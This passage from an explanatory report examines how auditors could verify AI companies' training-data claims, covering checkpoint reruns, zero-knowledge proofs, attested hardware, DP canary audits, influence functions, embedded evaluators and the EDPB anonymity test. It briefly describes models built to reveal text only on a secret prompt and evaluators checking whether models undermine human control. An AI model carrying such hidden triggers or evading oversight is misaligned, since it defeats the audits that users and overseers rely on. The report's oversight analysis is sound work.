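1. **Commit.** The company fixes the data, the code and the random seed in advance. The seed determines the order of the data, so the company can't pick a convenient batch later.
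2. **Save.** It stores the weights at regular intervals during training.
3. **Repeat.** The auditor chooses some intervals, reruns the training from one saved set of weights to the next, and compares the results.
4. **Test memory.** The auditor checks that each saved model has an unusually low loss on the data it supposedly saw last, because models briefly overfit to recent text.

The memory test takes little compute and works well if a company has misreported large amounts of data. A single hidden session is much harder to catch. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the company falsified one, an auditor who reruns 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of choosing it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to rerun 950, which takes almost as much compute as the original training. Even if the auditor reruns the right interval, one session in a batch of half a million sequences might change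 the weights by less than the numerical noise.

Cryptography could replace the spot checks. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor confirm that a computation followed certain rules without seeing its inputs. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used one to certify that every step of a DP training run sampled, clipped and added noise correctly. The auditor helps to generate the randomness, so the company can't choose weak noise. Certifying an image classifier with 91% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.55$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ took about 100 hours.

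That was a small model, and proving time rises steeply with size. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model with a batch of 16 images. At that speed, proving the 100,000 steps that Google used to train VaultGemma would take almost three years. Each step would also take longer to prove, because VaultGemma has a hundred times as many parameters and used far larger batches.

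Proofs about using a finished model have advanced much further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given reply came from it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that the prototype can produce proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on one processor. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model requires.

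FlashProve would let an auditor confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use, but it proves nothing about what that model was trained on. If FlashProve's overhead also applied to training, proving a run that normally costs $100 million would cost $7 to $9.5 billion. That figure is only a rough illustration, because training also involves computations that FlashProve does not cover.

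### Training on attested hardware

Secure hardware takes less computation because the auditor trusts a chip instead of a mathematical proof. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. If the attested program can read only the files on a committed list, and also signs the hash of the weights it produces, the signature ties the model to the list. Google's newer system for training Gboard on phone users' typing uses this kind of hardware.

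The keyboard models are tiny, whereas large models need many processors that constantly exchange data. A 2025 study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured training on four Nvidia processors in secure mode. Each step took about 8 times as long on average as it did without that mode, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model, because the software had to encrypt everything the processors sent one another. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic in hardware, which should remove most of the delay. That makes attestation the most realistic way to verify a chatbot's training run, but the study used only four processors, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

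The other weakness is physical access. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker has to connect a device to the server's memory. Here the company under audit owns the servers, so an auditor can't assume, as a cloud customer reasonably might, that nobody at the data center will do this. An auditor would want seals, cameras or unannounced inspections as well as signatures.

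### Testing a DP guarantee with canaries

When a company claims that training met a DP bound, an auditor can read the code, check the privacy unit and recalculate $\varepsilon$. A small bug can still invalidate the bound. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a published training method with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.21. Their attack succeeded often enough to show that the true value was at least 2.79, and they traced the discrepancy to a bug that made the noise too small.

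That audit trained many thousands of small models, which nobody could do with a chatbot. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a single run can be enough. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each toss from the model's behavior, and may skip the hard ones. If training satisfied $\varepsilon$-DP (ignoring $\delta$), the number of correct guesses out of $r$ obeys

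$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ correct}] \le \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}\left(r, \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right) \ge v\right]$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the auditor can expect to be right at most 88% of the time. The probability of getting 98 out of 100 right would then be about 0.03%, so such a score is strong evidence against the company's claim. The true $\varepsilon$ would be at least 2.7, with 95% confidence.

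A poor score doesn't confirm the claim, because the score could be low either because training was private or because the canaries were badly chosen. If the auditor guesses 60 out of 100 correctly, for example, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is barely above zero. The number of canaries also limits the audit. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 establish only that $\varepsilon \ge 3.5$, and refuting a claim of $\varepsilon = 8$ would take about 8,900 correct guesses in a row.

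How much leakage an audit detects depends heavily on the choice of canaries. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues compared their own canaries with earlier ones on a small Qwen model trained without DP. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 49.6% of their own canaries and 4.2% of the earlier ones. With the better canaries, they showed that a model trained at $\varepsilon = 4$ had an actual $\varepsilon$ of at least about 1. Nobody knows whether the gap between 1 and 4 is real privacy or leakage that a better audit would find.

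Extraction tests are even less sensitive. Noor and colleagues also trained their models with clipped gradients but no noise, which provides no DP guarantee. With Llama 3.2 1B, they then recovered at least half of the secrets starting at 50 copies instead of 10. With VaultGemma, they never recovered half, whether they fine-tuned it with DP, clipping alone or neither. An auditor who looked only for secrets in the model's output could easily conclude that a model trained with clipping alone had a privacy guarantee.

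The canaries also have to match the privacy unit. To test a guarantee that covers whole users, the auditor needs to plant invented users with thirty sessions each, because planting single messages would test a much weaker guarantee.

### Extraction tests with the weights in hand

An inside auditor's main advantage in checking the claim "we used it, but nobody can extract it" is access to the models saved before and after the session entered training. The auditor can calculate the probability of the mathematician's key sentence under both. Suppose it was $10^{-18}$ before and $10^{-6}$ after. An outside tester who tried a thousand times to extract the sentence would almost certainly fail, but something in the training between the two saves made it a trillion times more likely. Saving models more often would narrow down the cause.

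The auditor should test the model that users get, since later reinforcement learning can make old secrets easier to retrieve. Even a very low probability of retrieving a secret applies only to the prompts that the auditor tried. Che and colleagues planted leaks in fine-tuned language models with more than a billion parameters, and none of the standard audits they ran caught every leak.

Inside access helps most when a company has built its model to reveal a text only in response to a secret prompt. An auditor with that access can look for the prompt in the training data and in the software that serves the model, whereas an outsider would have to guess it. If the company is honest, extraction tests can support a statement like "we found no extraction in a million tries with these methods", which is useful but weaker than saying that extraction is impossible.

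### Whether the idea was passed on

None of this answers the mathematician's real question, which is whether the model can now explain the change of variables because of the session. Influence functions offer a first estimate. For an answer $y$ that uses the idea, the effect of including session $s$ among $n$ training examples is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(s)$$

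where $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the final weights. The estimate is large if training on the session pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. This can pick up an idea even when the wording differs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training texts were more often related to the answer by theme than by shared words.

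Influence-function estimates can help an auditor rank sessions by their likely influence on the model, but they can't prove that a particular session influenced it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that for neural networks these estimates often disagree with the result of retraining without the example. They describe small changes near the final weights, while retraining without the session could lead to quite different weights. The calculation also requires the session in the form used for training, so if it was turned into an exercise, the auditor has to find that exercise first.

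Retraining is the better test. If sessions enter only in the last stages of training, the company can restart from the weights saved just before those stages instead of starting from scratch. It trains several models with the session and several without it, changing the random seed each time, and counts how often each model uses the change of variables. With five models of each kind, if the session had no effect, the probability that all five trained with it would use the change of variables more often than any of the five trained without it is one in 252.

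The comparison fails if the second group still has access to anything made from the session, including a parent model that had already learned the idea. A large increase would be obvious, but telling 3% from 2% takes about 3,000 attempts per group, even assuming that the random seed doesn't affect the results, which it usually does.

If a company keeps the model's attempts at each practice task during reinforcement learning, an auditor can also check when the change of variables first appeared. If the model used it in its first attempts, before any update from the session or material derived from it, the model could evidently find the idea unaided. The session is the likely cause if the change of variables appeared only after hundreds of rewarded attempts at a task made from the mathematician's chat.

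### Checking a deletion

A developer that says "We deleted it" is making one claim about stored copies and another about its models. The auditor can search databases, backups, memory files and derived exercises for copies, but can't prove that no forgotten copy exists. To check the claim about the models, the auditor has to watch the retraining or check an attested record of it, because of the forging result. Testing whether the model has forgotten the text is not enough, because a model can pass one standard test of forgetting and fail another, as Che and colleagues show.

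Once the company has erased the chat and every record of its use, nobody can check which models trained on it. The company could avoid this by keeping a hash of the chat and a list of those models, but not the text. Testing the weights would then require the mathematician to supply a copy, and they would have good reason to hesitate before sending the proof to the company again.

### The evaluators now inside the companies

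Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its earlier *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a similar role for Accenture, a consulting firm. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

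| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Internal tools, about like those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing of models and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, attempts from training, monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control | Saved models, relevant training data, test results |
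| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | A few models, transcripts from past training and testing |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals |

The assessments' stated subjects are how models behave and how well the companies control them, not how the companies use customers' data, but some of the access would also be useful for a data audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow for access to source code and training data where an assessment needs them. If OpenAI builds practice tasks from users' coding sessions, METR might come across some of those tasks while it studies the reinforcement learning run.

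But an assessor can't decide on its own to search for the mathematician's proof. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve any further access. Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, but says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that level, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That limit would matter in a dispute over data, where the decisive evidence may be an engineer's memory of which files went into a training run.

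Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader, but it also limits publication. Anthropic can't veto a report but can demand redactions in set categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data and model architecture among them. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic decides what falls into a category. Proof that a session was in a training set is almost by definition customer data, so Anthropic could demand its redaction. METR could still announce its conclusion, and may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

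METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A report on training data would probably also give readers a clear answer but little evidence they could check.

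Privacy is another reason to keep evaluators away from users' chats. In the pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude without giving them access to raw conversations. A data audit could work under the same limit. The mathematician would give the auditor the text and permission to look for it, and the auditor would run the search without reading anyone else's sessions, except perhaps a few close matches.

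Companies could add this task to the existing programs. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. A promise about training data is easier to check than most of those commitments. Anthropic also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support these evaluators, including their access and independence.

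### The European test for an anonymous model

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, published a legal test that an auditor could apply (Opinion 28/2024). Earlier that year, Hamburg's authority had argued that language models do not store personal data. The EDPB rejected any such general rule and requires a case-by-case assessment.

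Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company must document how it chose and filtered its data, how it trained the model, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference and attempts to extract training text. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, regulators may conclude that the company has failed its duty to show compliance.

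The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave more practical advice in July 2025. It expects companies to test their models with attacks in many cases, and it accepts that protections around a model, such as access limits and output filters, can sometimes take the use of the whole system outside data protection law. This is a weaker requirement than removing the information from the weights. In 2025 the CNIL also started PANAME, a project to build software for such tests, so that companies and regulators don't have to build their own.

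A model that passes gains legal protection, because the EDPB says that data protection law doesn't apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model, even if the company trained it on personal data unlawfully. The mathematician could complain about the training but would have no claim under that law to have the model changed.

The test protects personal data but doesn't protect ideas. A chat containing the mathematician's name and unpublished work is personal data while the company can link it to the author. If the model later explains the change of variables to a rival without hinting at whose it was, it has probably revealed nothing about an identifiable person. The model could do this every time someone asks and still count as anonymous.
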